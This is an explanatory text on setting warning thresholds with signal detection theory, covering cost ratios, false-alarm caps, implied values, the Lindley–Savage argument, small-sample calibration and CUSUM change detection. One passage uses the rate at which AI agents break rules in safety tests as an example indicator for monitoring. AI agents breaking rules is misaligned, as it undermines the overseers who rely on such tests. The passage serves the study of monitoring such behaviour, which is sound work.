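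Even a second, confirmatory test didn't remove the problem in low-risk groups. Swets and colleagues report that among a company's employees, with a base rate of about 0.3%, the probability of infection after two positive results was only 13%. By the posterior form of the rule, acting on that probability makes sense only if R is at least 6.7. R could be that high for offering another test but not for denying someone insurance, so the same result might justify only the first action.

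### Only the avertable loss counts

The numerator of R is the cost of a miss minus the cost of a hit, so it excludes damage that would happen with or without the warning and subtracts what people spend on responding.

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 billion and a false alarm $10 million. If a warning could prevent the whole loss, R would be about 10,000 and the office would warn in 95% of noise quarters. If a warning could prevent 1% of the loss, net of the cost of the response, R would be 100 and the false-alarm rate would be 26%. If it could save only $10 million, R would be 1, and the office would raise its criterion to 2.95 and miss 83% of catastrophes. On these costs that would be the right choice, because most of its warnings would achieve very little. If nobody could act on a warning, R would be zero and the office should never warn, however large the loss.

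R therefore depends on both the danger and the available response. An evacuation plan raises R, so it justifies warning on weaker evidence. Delay can lower R, so a score that justified a warning while there was time to act may not justify one a year later. R is also larger when the warning goes to a regulator who can halt a dangerous activity than when it goes to people who can do nothing about it.

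By 2000, new HIV therapies were prolonging patients' lives, and better confirmatory tests had made false diagnoses rare. Swets and colleagues argued that doctors should therefore be more willing to test, and that almost every adult should be screened. Although treatment had made the disease less deadly, the cost ratio had risen because an early diagnosis could now prevent much more of the harm.

A response may also fail, which raises the threshold. Pauker and Kassirer's standard medical threshold, introduced in 1975, covers only the risk of a wrong diagnosis. In *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk*, Felder and Mayrhofer (2017) add the risk that treatment fails. If the fruit grower's heaters save the crop only half the time, lighting them saves $25,000 on average when frost comes, and the threshold doubles from 4% to 8%. If they work less than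 4% of the time, lighting them isn't worth the cost even when frost is certain.

### What the warner must be willing to state

The costs must all be on one scale. A warner who can't price a life or a cancelled flight may still be able to say how many false alarms one averted disaster is worth. Swets and colleagues suggest, for example, that a forecaster of severe weather might care twice as much about being right when the storm comes as when it doesn't. Somebody still has to choose the ratio, and CREATE (2022), a research centre at the University of Southern California that proposed using signal detection theory in aviation security, calls the acceptable trade-off between the two errors "an inherently subjective value judgment". It is harder to say whether any ratio makes sense when the loss is unbounded or unknown.

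The rule is also risk-neutral on the chosen scale, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 billion counts the same as a certain loss of $1 million. Many people would pay more than $1 million to avoid that chance. A warner who shares this preference can enter the larger loss at more than its dollar value, and the rule will then minimise the average of the adjusted costs. This adjustment is legitimate, but R then no longer depends on financial estimates alone, and two warners with the same estimates may use different values of R.

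Finally, the warner needs a base rate. In a paper on how values should affect scientists' standards of evidence, Kaivanto and Steel (2019) conclude that nobody can set a threshold sensibly without one. The base rate doesn't have to be certain. If the office thinks this quarter's probability of danger is equally likely to be 0.2% or 3.8%, it can use the average, 2%, because expected cost changes linearly with the probability of danger.

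A badly wrong estimate of the base rate raises the expected cost substantially, though. With R = 100 and a true base rate of 2%, an office that believed the rate was 0.2% would incur about twice the minimum expected cost from false alarms and misses, and one that believed it was 20% would incur about 1.7 times the minimum. Brown suggests that the Neyman–Pearson rule may be more appropriate where the base rate is hard to determine or the two errors can't be weighed against each other.

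## Is it inconsistent to fix the false-alarm rate?

An office that caps its false-alarm rate and an office that minimises expected cost both warn above some likelihood ratio, so each operates at a point on the same ROC curve. If they choose the same point, they issue identical warnings. Critics of the Neyman–Pearson rule argue from this overlap that anyone who sets the cap, α, has given misses a weight relative to false alarms, whether or not they calculated it, and that keeping α at 5% everywhere means changing that weight from case to case without a reason.

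### From a cap to a cost ratio

The expected-cost criterion is the point where the likelihood ratio equals the odds against danger divided by R. Solving for R gives the *implied cost ratio* of any criterion, however the warner arrived at it:

implied R = odds against signal / likelihood ratio at the criterion

For the office with α = 5%, the likelihood ratio at the criterion is 3.63. At a 2% base rate the odds against danger are 49, so the implied R is 49/3.63, or 13.5. The office is acting as if the loss averted by one correct warning were worth 13.5 false alarms. The same cap implies other values at other base rates:

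| Base rate | Odds against signal | Implied R at α = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 2.5 |
| 2% | 49 | 13.5 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 275 |

The office does the same thing in all three rows. At the 2% base rate, a stricter false-alarm cap of 1% implies an R of only 3.5. Limiting misses to 5% instead implies an R of about 180, and limiting them to 1% implies about 700. Conversely, an office that believes R is 10 will have a false-alarm rate of 3.6%, which it could announce as a cap without mentioning costs.

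To calculate an implied ratio, the office needs a base rate and the distribution of scores when a signal is present. With a single indicator, it can apply a false-alarm cap without either, so it can follow the Neyman–Pearson rule for years without being able to say how much weight it has given a miss relative to a false alarm.

The implied ratio also changes when the indicator improves. This table keeps the base rate at 2%:

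| Separation | Hit rate at α = 5% | Likelihood ratio at the criterion | Implied R | Best α if R stays at 13.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 3.1 | 16 | 3.7% |
| 2 | 64% | 3.6 | 13.5 | 5.0% |
| 3 | 91% | 1.5 | 32 | 2.7% |
| 4 | 99% | 0.24 | 203 | 1.0% |

With a separation of 4, the office catches nearly every danger well before it reaches a 5% false-alarm rate. To use up the full 5%, it must also warn on scores that are up to four times more probable under noise than under signal. If it had kept R at 13.5, it would have cut its false-alarm rate to 1% and still caught 95% of dangers. Over 1,000 quarters, staying at 5% adds about 39 false alarms and catches less than one more danger, which is about 52 extra false alarms per extra danger caught. An office that set R at 13.5 because it would accept only that many false alarms to catch one more danger has no reason to accept 52.

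### Values recovered from thresholds

*Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* (Kaivanto and Steel, 2019) applies this translation to a debate among philosophers of science about "inductive risk". The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that how sure scientists must be before they accept a hypothesis depends on how serious a mistake would be. In his example, they should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Kaivanto and Steel asked how much more evidence is needed, and what values a threshold already in use implies.

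Their tuberculosis example uses a cost ratio that Lee Lusted published in 1971, which puts R at 400. Lusted got it by asking physicians how they valued correct and mistaken diagnoses. He asked about value to the patient and to society, but also about the physician's fee, self-esteem and reputation with colleagues. Kaivanto and Steel keep R at 400, assume a test with a separation of 1, and vary only the base rate. The error rates below are calculated from their inputs and differ slightly from the rounded rates they print.

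| Population | Base rate | Likelihood ratio needed | False-alarm rate | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.05% | 5.0 | 1.7% | 13% |
| Romania, 2006 | 0.12% | 2.1 | 11% | 40% |
| Lusaka province, Zambia, 2009 | 0.87% | 0.28 | 78% | 96% |

The costs of a missed case surely differ between these places, and Kaivanto and Steel hold them equal only to isolate the effect of the base rate, which is very large. If clinics used this test with a 5% false-alarm cap, they would find only 26% of cases in each place, but the implied R would be about 640 in the United States, 270 in Romania and 36 in Lusaka. Taken literally, these values would mean that a missed case in Lusaka counts about an eighteenth as much as one in the United States.

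The same thing can happen inside one country. In 2003 tuberculosis was 15 times as common in Rio de Janeiro's state prisons as in the state's general population. Kaivanto and Steel note that applying the general population's threshold to such a group can be interpreted as placing a lower value on its members' lives.

Their lead-poisoning example uses costs that DeBaun and Sox estimated in 1991. A missed case cost $6,159, nearly all of it in lost earnings and similar indirect harm, and a detected case cost $4,361. A false alarm cost $168 and a correct negative $63. R is therefore 1,798/105, or about 17. With 12% of people affected, the test should count as positive whenever the likelihood ratio is above 0.43, so some results that are weak evidence against poisoning still count as positive.

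On those figures, a 5% false-alarm rate would be too low for any ordinary test. The best rate is 28% at a separation of 2 and falls to 5% only at a separation of about 3.7. A clinic that kept the rate at 5% with a separation of 2 would incur avoidable error costs of about $83 per person tested, compared with $43 at the best threshold.

Kaivanto and Steel then consider the 5% level that many scientific fields require for publication. With a separation of 2, that level minimises expected cost only if the odds against a typical hypothesis, multiplied by the ratio of false-positive cost to false-negative cost, equal 3.63. This means a false positive must be 1.8 times as bad as a false negative if the odds are 2 to 1 against, while a false negative must be almost three times as bad as a false positive if they are 10 to 1 against.

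This is a problem for both defenders and critics of the 5% convention. Someone who thinks the odds against a hypothesis are six to one, and that a false positive is twice as bad as a false negative, gets a product of 12, which makes 5% too lenient. Others have argued that α should be higher than 5% where a false negative is ten times as bad as a false positive. That doesn't follow without an estimate of how often the hypotheses are true, because if the odds against them are more than about 36 to 1, even 5% is too high.

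Kaivanto and Steel define implied values as those that would support a threshold if someone accepted them. They warn that the people who use a threshold may have chosen it out of convenience or inertia, so the implied ratio does not reveal their motives. It is useful mainly for asking warners whether they would defend it. An office that is unwilling to defend 13.5 false alarms per averted danger should either move its criterion or explain which input is wrong.

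Implied ratios can also reveal differences between people who think they are applying the same standard. In *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions*, Herzog (2016) recovered these ratios from the trauma-triage thresholds of 28 emergency physicians. The middle 90% of the distribution ran from 16 to 45, so the weight given to a patient's possible injury depended on the physician. Some of that spread may reflect different beliefs about how common serious injuries are, since a threshold determines only the combination of R and the base rate.

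### The Lindley–Savage argument

An implied ratio that changes from case to case is not in itself a contradiction, though it looks suspicious. Dennis Lindley and Leonard Savage, two statisticians who favoured Bayesian methods, tried to derive a contradiction from it. Birnbaum (1977) criticised their argument in *The Neyman-Pearson Theory as Decision Theory, and as Inference Theory*, but also wrote out a formal version of it.

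The argument concerns preferences between policies, each described only by its false-alarm rate and its miss rate. It needs two assumptions.

The first is that the office considers some pair of different policies equally good, which is hard to deny. A policy with no errors is better than one with no false alarms and 10% misses, which is better than one with 10% of each. If both error rates rise together from zero to 10%, at some point the office should be indifferent between the resulting policy and the one with only misses, because otherwise its preference would flip without passing through a tie.

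The second is that if the office is indifferent between two policies, it should stay indifferent when a coin toss decides whether it uses the one it picked or a third policy. Suppose the office thinks a false-alarm rate of 1% with 63% misses is exactly as good as a false-alarm rate of 5% with 36% misses. It picks one of these policies, and then someone tosses a coin. On heads, the office uses a criterion of 1 instead, which gives 16% false alarms and 16% misses. On tails, it uses the policy it picked. Since it thinks the two policies are equally good, it shouldn't mind which one it picked.

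But the two gambles have error rates of their own, halfway between those of their parts:

| Policy on tails | False-alarm rate of the gamble | Miss rate of the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1% false alarms, 63% misses | 8.5% | 39.5% |
| 5% false alarms, 36% misses | 10.5% | 26% |

Originally the office would accept 4 more points of false alarms for 27 fewer points of misses. Between the two gambles, it accepts 2 more for 13.5 fewer, the same ratio of 6.75 to 1. On a graph with one error on each axis, the line joining the two gambles is therefore parallel to the line joining the two original policies. Changing the policy on heads and the bias of the coin extends this result to the whole graph, so the office's indifference lines must all be straight and parallel.

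An expected-cost office adds up misses and false alarms at a fixed exchange rate, so policies with the same total lie on one straight line, and the lines for different totals are parallel. Here the rate is 6.75, which at a 2% base rate means an R of about 7.3. The office should then prefer a false-alarm rate of about 2.5% to either of the policies it began with. Birnbaum quotes Savage's conclusion that you are "a Bayesian, whether you thought you wanted to be or not".

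That claim is slightly too strong, because the argument fixes only the rate of exchange, which combines the base rate with R. A warner with consistent preferences behaves like someone with a base rate and a cost ratio, but we can't infer either number from those preferences.

A false-alarm cap fails the test if the office takes it as a complete account of its preferences. An office that cares only about misses once a 5% cap is met would be indifferent between false-alarm rates of 1% and 5% if both came with 50% misses. If a fair coin decided between the 1% policy and one with 9% false alarms and 10% misses, the overall rates would be 5% false alarms and 30% misses, which the cap allows. Replacing the 1% policy with the 5% policy in that gamble would leave misses at 30% but raise false alarms to 7%, which the cap forbids. Such an office would also let false alarms rise from 1% to 5% to prevent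 the smallest fraction of misses, but would not let them rise from 5% to 5.1% even to prevent all misses.

Hardly anyone treats a cap that way. Neyman and Pearson expected the investigator to balance the two errors when choosing α, and an office that chooses 5% after looking at its ROC curve has made a single choice, which is consistent with an R of 13.5. In the lecture that opens *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962), by Savage, Bartlett and colleagues, Savage accepted that his opponents use judgement to choose among error rates and that they say so. He objected that they treat each choice as free, when earlier choices should constrain later ones. He also conceded that the alternative has "serious defects", because people find it hard to state their odds precisely or honestly.

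### Two indicators under one cap

We therefore need at least two choices to show that fixing α is a mistake. Suppose the office uses a weak indicator, with a separation of 1, in half of its quarters and a strong one, with a separation of 3, in the other half. The danger is equally common in both halves. Holding each indicator at α = 5% gives hit rates of 26% and 91%, an average of 58.6%.

At those settings, one more percentage point of false alarms would buy about 3.1 points of hits from the weak indicator but only 1.5 from the strong one. The office could therefore catch more dangers by allowing more false alarms from the weak indicator and fewer from the strong one, until both buy hits at the same rate. That happens at a common likelihood ratio of about 2.7:

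| | Weak indicator | Strong indicator | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate 5% caps** | | | |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Hit rate | 26.0% | 91.2% | 58.6% |
| **One likelihood-ratio threshold** | | | |
| False-alarm rate | 6.7% | 3.3% | 5% |
| Hit rate | 30.8% | 87.8% | 59.3% |

The common threshold catches more dangers with the same number of false alarms. This holds whatever cost ratio and base rate the two halves share, so the office can't defend its separate caps by refusing to state either. The textbook chapter *Hypothesis Testing* makes the general point that using the same α in problems with different sample sizes is "inadmissible", meaning that another procedure does at least as well in every respect and better in some. The example is a case of this because averaging nine independent readings from the weak indicator would produce a separation of 3.

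The problem comes from applying the cap to each indicator separately. If the office treats the choice of indicator as part of the evidence and caps its overall false-alarm rate at 5%, the Neyman–Pearson lemma leads to the common threshold. The example gives no reason to think 5% is the wrong overall rate, and it does not apply to an office that always uses the same indicator.

The gain is also small. At a 2% base rate, the common threshold would catch one more danger in roughly 1,700 years. Leaving α unchanged after the indicator improves greatly is a bigger mistake, with 39 needless false alarms per 1,000 quarters in the earlier example, but it is a mistake only if R has stayed the same.

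There may even be a good reason to cap each indicator's false-alarm rate separately. If the weak indicator covers one town and the strong indicator another, the common threshold raises the first town's false-alarm rate to 6.7% to improve the average hit rate. Residents there could reasonably object to more false alarms because their equipment is worse. The average hit rate doesn't reflect who bears the false alarms. A fixed cap may also restrain a warner who would gain from moving the criterion, though that is an argument about incentives, not consistency.

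### Is a warning an act or a statement of evidence?

Birnbaum accepted the logic of the Lindley–Savage argument but denied that it applies to most scientific uses of tests. He distinguished deciding *to* do something from deciding *that* something is well supported. A lamp manufacturer tests 25 lamps from a batch and decides to sell the batch if fewer than three are defective. A geneticist concludes that two genes lie on the same chromosome, and reports the test's error rates so that colleagues can judge how strong the evidence is.

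Birnbaum rejected the coin-toss assumption for statements of evidence. He sometimes preferred a test with a 5% chance of each error to a test with a 10% chance of one and no chance of the other, although he didn't mind which error had the 10% chance. The balanced test always gives fairly strong evidence, while the lopsided tests give either conclusive or weak evidence. Tossing a coin to choose between the lopsided tests also gives a 5% chance of each error on average, but never the fairly strong evidence he wanted. In other research, such as mapping a chromosome, he would have preferred a lopsided test because only conclusive evidence would complete the map.

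This reply is good for the geneticist but poor for the warning office, because an alarm closes a road or starts an evacuation whatever test was behind it. Two policies with the same false-alarm and miss rates lead to the same precautions equally often and leave the same number of dangers without a response. In Birnbaum's terms, a warning is a decision *to* do something, like selling the lamps, and he did not dispute the argument as it applies to such decisions.

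The lamp example also shows why someone in that position should look at both errors. If a good batch has 4% defective lamps and a bad one has 10%, the manufacturer's rule leads it to withhold about 8% of good batches and sell about 54% of bad ones. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much selling a bad batch costs and how often bad batches occur.

Birnbaum's distinction is still useful. He noted that a finding about linked genes may serve both as a scientific conclusion and as advice to a family deciding whether to have another child, and that these are separate problems even when the data are the same. A warner can separate them too, by publishing the score and its likelihood ratio as evidence and setting the alarm by a criterion that takes costs into account. He also thought that people who distrust every available model of their decision may reasonably seek firm conclusions first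 and then act on them. Many warners are in that position, but this approach gives them no way to choose between a 1% and a 5% standard for "firm", and Birnbaum admitted that nothing in the theory determines such choices.

In *The Distinction Between Inference and Decision*, published in the same journal issue, Lindley (1977) agreed that people can draw inferences without making decisions. But he held that every decision first requires an inference about the probability of each possibility given the data. A mayor therefore needs more than a likelihood ratio to decide whether to evacuate.

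A warner has a different reason to question the coin toss, because the total cost of false alarms may not be proportional to their number. Suppose people ignore the office once it has raised three false alarms in a year. Five false alarms a year would then be worse than one by far more than the cost of four evacuations. The number of extra false alarms the office should accept to prevent one miss would change as false alarms became more frequent, so its indifference lines would curve and a single R would no longer describe its preferences. The office could still minimise expected cost, but it would have to count lost trust as a cost. If trust collapses near a known false-alarm rate, a cap on false alarms might be a reasonable approximation.

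### Pearson's doubts and Neyman's refusal

The two founders of the rule gave different reasons for leaving base rates out of it. In *Some Thoughts on Statistical Inference*, Pearson (1962) recalled that he and Neyman had been "certainly aware" that inferences must use prior information and that decisions must account for utilities. His reason was practical. If he had to supply a prior probability by introspection, he might give "widely different Bayesian probabilities for the same set of states" at different times (quoted in Mayo). He doubted that basing the mathematics on such vague numbers would help him think clearly.

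On Mayo's reading, Pearson also had an answer to the charge of inconsistency. He built a test by listing the possible results, ordering them by how strongly they counted against the hypothesis, and only then working out how often chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme as each one. The last step resembles asking what a pass mark means. A score of 65% in an examination is poor evidence of knowledge if people who know a fifth of the material often reach it. The investigator uses error rates to interpret a result, so two tests with different error rates answer different questions and can disagree without contradiction. They contradict each other only if somebody acts automatically according to which side of the cutoff the result falls on.

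A standing warning service acts in roughly that way, so this answer is a better defence of the analyst than of the service. Mayo presents Pearson's view as an account of learning from experiments, and notes that even critics of the theory find the behavioural reading sensible for decisions such as accepting a shipment.

In *Two Breakthroughs in the Theory of Statistical Decision Making*, Neyman (1962) objected on principle to statisticians filling in a missing base rate with an assumption, such as treating all possibilities as equally likely. He wrote that permitting or prescribing such substitutes is "dogmatic and solves no problem". Without a base rate, the implied ratio can't be calculated, so there is no basis for saying that the office values a miss at 13.5 false alarms.

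Neyman was happy to use a base rate that the problem supplied. When a hybrid plant fertilises itself, Mendel's laws imply that a third of the offspring showing the dominant trait are pure-bred, and he was willing to use that third as a base rate. He also accepted base rates learned from records. In his example, a doctor who sees patients at two clinics gets a test count of 5 for one patient at each. Past records include 100 patients with a count of 5 and 200 with a count of 6 at the first clinic, and 1,000 and 500 at the second. A formula by the statistician Herbert Robbins then gives estimates of 12 and 3 for the two patients' true levels. The first estimate is higher because high levels are much more common among the first clinic's patients.

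Neyman was even more impressed by an earlier result of Robbins's, on deciding many separate problems together. In Robbins's example, each problem has a separation of 2, like the office's indicator, and the two errors matter equally. Testing each problem on its own gives an error rate of 16%. Robbins used the average of all the scores to estimate what share of the problems were signal, and set the criterion accordingly. If a tenth of the problems are signal and there are enough of them to estimate that share well, the error rate falls to about 7%. Neyman conceded that some would find the method "revolting", since the verdict on one manufacturer's shoes would depend on defects in another's. But Robbins's criterion is the expected-cost criterion for R = 1, with the base rate estimated from the data.

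So Neyman's refusal helps only where there is nothing to estimate from, and it doesn't justify a frost forecaster or a tuberculosis clinic in ignoring its own records. The office, by contrast, can't use Robbins's method. With a 2% base rate its scores would average only 0.04, and after 156 years of quarterly readings the standard error of that average would still be as large as the average itself.

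Nor does the refusal rescue separate caps for two indicators, whose fault doesn't depend on the value of the base rate. And declining to name a base rate doesn't stop the office from acting. It still has to put its criterion somewhere, and each position suits some combinations of base rate and cost ratio and not others. (A minimax rule, which makes the worst case as mild as possible, can choose a position without a base rate, but it too needs costs.)

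Without a base rate, the office can still publish the combinations of probability and value that suit its cap. For example, it could state that the 5% cap suits someone who thinks the danger has a 10% chance each quarter and values an averted loss at 2.5 false alarms, or someone who thinks the chance is 0.1% and values an averted loss at 275. A reader who accepts 0.1% but values an averted loss at 1,000 false alarms would then know that the criterion is too strict for them. They would set it at 1 instead of 1.645 and accept false alarms in 16% of noise quarters.

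## Can either rule be calibrated with little data and constant monitoring?

A real office has to estimate the distribution of its scores in noise quarters from a limited record, and it checks its indicator every week. The office described so far knew this distribution exactly and treated each quarter as a separate decision.

### How many quiet quarters does a 5% cap take?

The obvious way to apply a 5% cap, putting the criterion where 5% of past noise scores lie above it, would give a different criterion with another record of the same length. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated this with the same two bell curves as the office's. They set the criterion this way in each of 1,000 simulated data sets, each with about 500 noise cases. Only about half of the resulting criteria had a true false-alarm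 rate below 5%.

Their remedy uses only the ranking of the noise scores:

1. Set aside some noise cases that played no part in building the indicator.
2. Sort their scores from lowest to highest.
3. For each score on the list, calculate the probability that a criterion placed there would break the cap.
4. Pick the lowest score for which that probability is at most some tolerance δ, such as 5%, and warn only above it.

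Step 3 sounds impossible without the true distribution, but it needs only the binomial formula. Let q be the score that exactly 5% of noise cases exceed. Nobody knows q, but each noise case has a 95% chance of falling below it. A criterion at the k-th lowest of n scores breaks the cap only if it lies below q, and that happens only if at least k of the n scores fell below q. So

P(cap broken) = Σ (from j = k to n) C(n, j) × (1 − α)^j × α^(n − j)

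The safest choice on the list is the highest score, which breaks the cap only if all n scores fell below q. That has probability (1 − α)^n. If even this exceeds δ, no score on the list will do, so the office needs

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

For 95% confidence the formula gives these minimums:

| Cap on the false-alarm rate | Noise cases needed | Years of quarterly scores |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 7 |
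| 5% | 59 | 15 |
| 1% | 299 | 75 |

The minimum record of 59 cases gives a poor criterion. The office must use the highest noise score it has ever seen, typically about 2.27, which gives a hit rate of about 39%, compared with 64% if the office knew the noise distribution. With 500 cases, which would take 125 years to collect at one score per quarter, the office could let 16 past scores lie above the criterion (the naive method would allow 25), and the hit rate would rise to about 57%.

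A miss cap requires the same number of signal cases, so limiting misses to 5% with 95% confidence requires 59 past catastrophes. Tong and colleagues faced a similar problem with data from the Early Warning Project, which assesses the risk of mass atrocities. Of 6,365 observations covering about 50 years, only 60 preceded the start of a state-led mass killing. They suggested that a miss cap of 20%, with 90% confidence, might be reasonable for political scientists who could accept false alarms in up to 40% of the other cases. At those limits, the system would catch 48 of the 60 killings and raise about 2,500 false alarms.

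The shortage of data also affects the expected-cost rule, which needs a base rate. After 59 quarters without a catastrophe, the office can say with 95% confidence only that the base rate is below 5% a quarter, because 0.95^59 is just under 5%. With R = 100, a base rate of 5% gives a criterion of 0.17 and a base rate of 0.02% gives 2.96, but the record is too short to distinguish between these base rates.

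Feng, Zhou and Tong (2020), in *Imbalanced classification*, add that assigning the costs is sometimes "difficult or immoral". For such cases, they mention the convention of setting the cost ratio equal to the odds against the rarer class. The base rate and R then cancel, so the office warns whenever the likelihood ratio is above 1. This is convenient, but it assumes that a danger ten times rarer is ten times worse to miss, an assumption that would need to be justified.

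### When the background changes

The ranking method assumes that future noise will look like past noise. If ordinary scores rose by half a standard deviation, the office's criterion of 1.645 would give false alarms in 13% of noise quarters instead of 5%. A rise of one standard deviation would raise that to 26%. If ordinary scores fell, the criterion would become needlessly strict.

*Quickest Change Detection in the Presence of a Nuisance Change* (Lau and Tay, 2019) studies this problem in motor bearings. A sensor monitors the motor for the vibration of a failing bearing, but its readings also change when the motor goes from idle to active. A detector based only on the idle state can mistake that change for a fault. Lau and Tay's procedure compares each run of readings with both the idle and active backgrounds, and it worked better than separate detectors for the two changes. But it requires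 knowing in advance what the readings look like in the active state.

Someone monitoring AI often can't record the background in advance, as an engineer can by running the motor. Suppose the indicator is the rate at which AI agents break rules in safety tests. Its ordinary level may change whenever developers release a new model, testers rewrite the tests, or companies give the agents different work, and no one can record the background of a model that doesn't exist yet. If each background lasts a year, the office gets only four quarterly scores from it. By the formula, the office can then guarantee only that its false-alarm rate is below 53%.

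The office would also have to decide whether a jump in the scores came from a change in the background or from the danger itself, the same distinction it was supposed to use the indicator to make.

### Fifty-two looks a year

Weekly scoring would give the office 59 cases in less than 14 months. It would also give it 52 chances a year to be wrong. If the scores are independent and each look has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a quiet year is

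1 − 0.95^52 ≈ 93%

and the office should expect two or three.

To bring the yearly chance of a false alarm down to 5%, a weekly monitor would have to cut its false-alarm rate per look to about 0.1%. Its criterion would rise to 3.09, and with a separation of 2 each look would catch only 14% of dangers. The ranking method would then need about 3,040 noise weeks, or 58 years, to guarantee the lower rate. Scoring more often wouldn't shorten the record needed to guarantee a 5% yearly chance, which is about 58 years at any frequency.

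An office could use fewer scores if it assumed that noise scores follow a bell curve, since a few dozen give a fair estimate of the curve's mean and width. The guarantee would then depend on the assumed shape of the far tail, where the office has no data. Real weekly scores also tend to resemble the previous week's. This makes the yearly chance of a false alarm lower than 93%, but it means that 59 weeks of scores carry less information than 59 independent cases.

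### Adding up weak evidence

Judging each week on its own also wastes evidence, because a danger that persists will usually produce a run of raised scores. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed keeping a running total instead. His *cumulative-sum* procedure, or CUSUM, starts at zero and each week does the following:

new total = max(0, old total + ln(likelihood ratio of this week's score))

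The office warns when the total reaches a threshold b. In weeks with only noise, the logarithm is negative on average, so the total stays near zero. Once the danger begins, the total tends to climb.

Suppose a weekly score has a standard deviation of 1 and a mean that rises from 0 to 1 when the danger starts. The log likelihood ratio of a score x is then x − 0.5. If negative totals are reset to 0, scores of 0.2, −0.3, 1.4, 0.9, 1.8 and 1.9 give running totals of 0, 0, 0.9, 1.3, 2.6 and 4.0. With a threshold of 3.7, the office warns in the sixth week, although no single score was remarkable.

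A false-alarm rate per look no longer describes such a procedure well, so the sequential version of the Neyman–Pearson rule limits the average time between false alarms instead. The office chooses the shortest average it will tolerate, γ, and then minimises the delay between the start of the danger and the warning. Gary Lorden put the problem in this form in 1971, measuring delay in the worst case over every possible starting time and run of earlier scores. He proved that Page's procedure is as good as any when γ is very large, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work. George Moustakides later proved that the procedure is exactly optimal for every γ, as long as the office knows both distributions and the scores are independent.

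Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give the first-order formula for the delay:

delay ≈ ln γ / I

Here I, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average log likelihood ratio of a score once the danger is under way. For a shift of one standard deviation, I is 0.5, so making false alarms ten times rarer adds ln 10 / 0.5, or about 4.6 weeks, to the delay.

The table uses standard approximations for this example to compare the running total with a criterion applied to each week separately. A delay of one week means the warning came in the first week of danger.

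| Average time between false alarms | Average delay, each week judged separately | Average delay, cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 21 weeks | 7.8 weeks |
| 50 years | 111 weeks | 12.3 weeks |

For a danger that persists and leaves time to respond, a strict limit on false alarms mostly means warning a few weeks later, which weakens the usual complaint that such a limit means missing the danger. If only an immediate warning is useful, the office should judge each score separately. Xie and colleagues note that this maximises the chance of detecting a change at the moment it happens.

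Reducing false alarms also delays detection much more when the signal is faint. The divergence I is half the square of the shift, so for a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation it is only 0.005. Making false alarms ten times rarer would then add about 460 weeks, or nearly nine years, to the detection delay.

Setting b = ln γ guarantees the chosen average gap between false alarms, but it is cautious. For a gap of five years, it gives a threshold of 5.6, which in this example would produce a false alarm only about once in 32 years. The more exact threshold of 3.7 depends on knowing the noise mean. *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (2011) finds that error in estimating this mean from past data has "a profound effect" on a CUSUM. If the office estimates the mean from 59 weeks of data, the standard error is 0.13. If the true mean is 0.13 above the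 estimate, the average gap shrinks from five years to a little over two, and if it is 0.13 below, the gap grows to almost twelve. *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026), which deals with short factory production runs, recommends at least 100 baseline samples when the guarantee has to be firm.

### Putting a price on delay

The mathematician Albert Shiryaev worked out the sequential version of the expected-cost rule in the 1960s. He minimised

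P(warning before the danger starts) + λ × average delay

where λ is the cost of a week's delay divided by the cost of a false alarm. If a false alarm costs $10 million and each week of delay costs $2 million, λ is 0.2.

Shiryaev's rule needs a base rate, usually a constant probability ρ that the danger will start in any given week. The office keeps a running probability that the danger has already started. Each week it raises that probability slightly, to allow for a start since the last check, and then multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio of the new score. With ρ = 0.16% (about 2% a quarter), a score of 1.5 in the earlier example would raise a probability of 10% to about 23%. The office warns when the probability reaches a fixed threshold. No formula as simple as 1/(1 + R) gives that threshold, because an office that stays quiet this week can still warn next week on better evidence.

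Halme and Koivunen (2026) point out in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* that for a suitable λ the same rule also minimises delay under a cap on the probability of a premature warning. Each watch in Shiryaev's problem ends with one warning, so over many watches the cap limits the share of warnings that are false, rather than α. The office can't apply this cap without a base rate. To keep the false share below 5%, it would wait until the danger was 95% probable.

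The two approaches come together when the danger is very rare. *On Optimality Properties of the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2007) shows that as ρ approaches zero, Shiryaev's rule turns into one that tracks a different total:

new total = (1 + old total) × likelihood ratio of this week's score

This formula contains no base rate. The rule is also exactly optimal under a cap on the frequency of false alarms, if the office adds up the expected delays for all possible starting weeks instead of looking at the worst one. An office that believes its danger is rare can therefore avoid arguing about how to weigh the evidence, but choosing the threshold still requires the same judgement about costs as before.

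The procedures perform similarly in practice. Halme and Koivunen simulated a shift of half a standard deviation and set each procedure to average 1,000 observations before a false alarm. CUSUM had the shortest delay when the change came at the start, which is its worst case, and the Bayesian procedures were faster for later changes.

A constant penalty for each week of delay may be wrong for a danger that spreads. Vincent Poor studied penalties that grow exponentially with delay and found that the best procedure under a false-alarm cap is a CUSUM with a small constant added each week. If the harm grows by 10% a week, the constant is ln 1.1, or about 0.095. The CUSUM total then climbs a little faster after the danger starts and falls a little more slowly in quiet weeks. The office has to know the growth rate of the harm, but not its total size.

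### Choosing α after seeing the evidence

All these procedures assume that the office knows what a warning will lead to, but the stakes often become clear only as the evidence comes in. Grünwald (2022), in *Beyond Neyman-Pearson*, imagines a vaccine trial whose organisers plan to vaccinate everyone over 60 if the vaccine passes. The result is far stronger than they needed, and the virus may be spreading faster than they expected, so they now consider vaccinating everyone over 40. If the vaccine didn't work, they would lose more than under the original plan.

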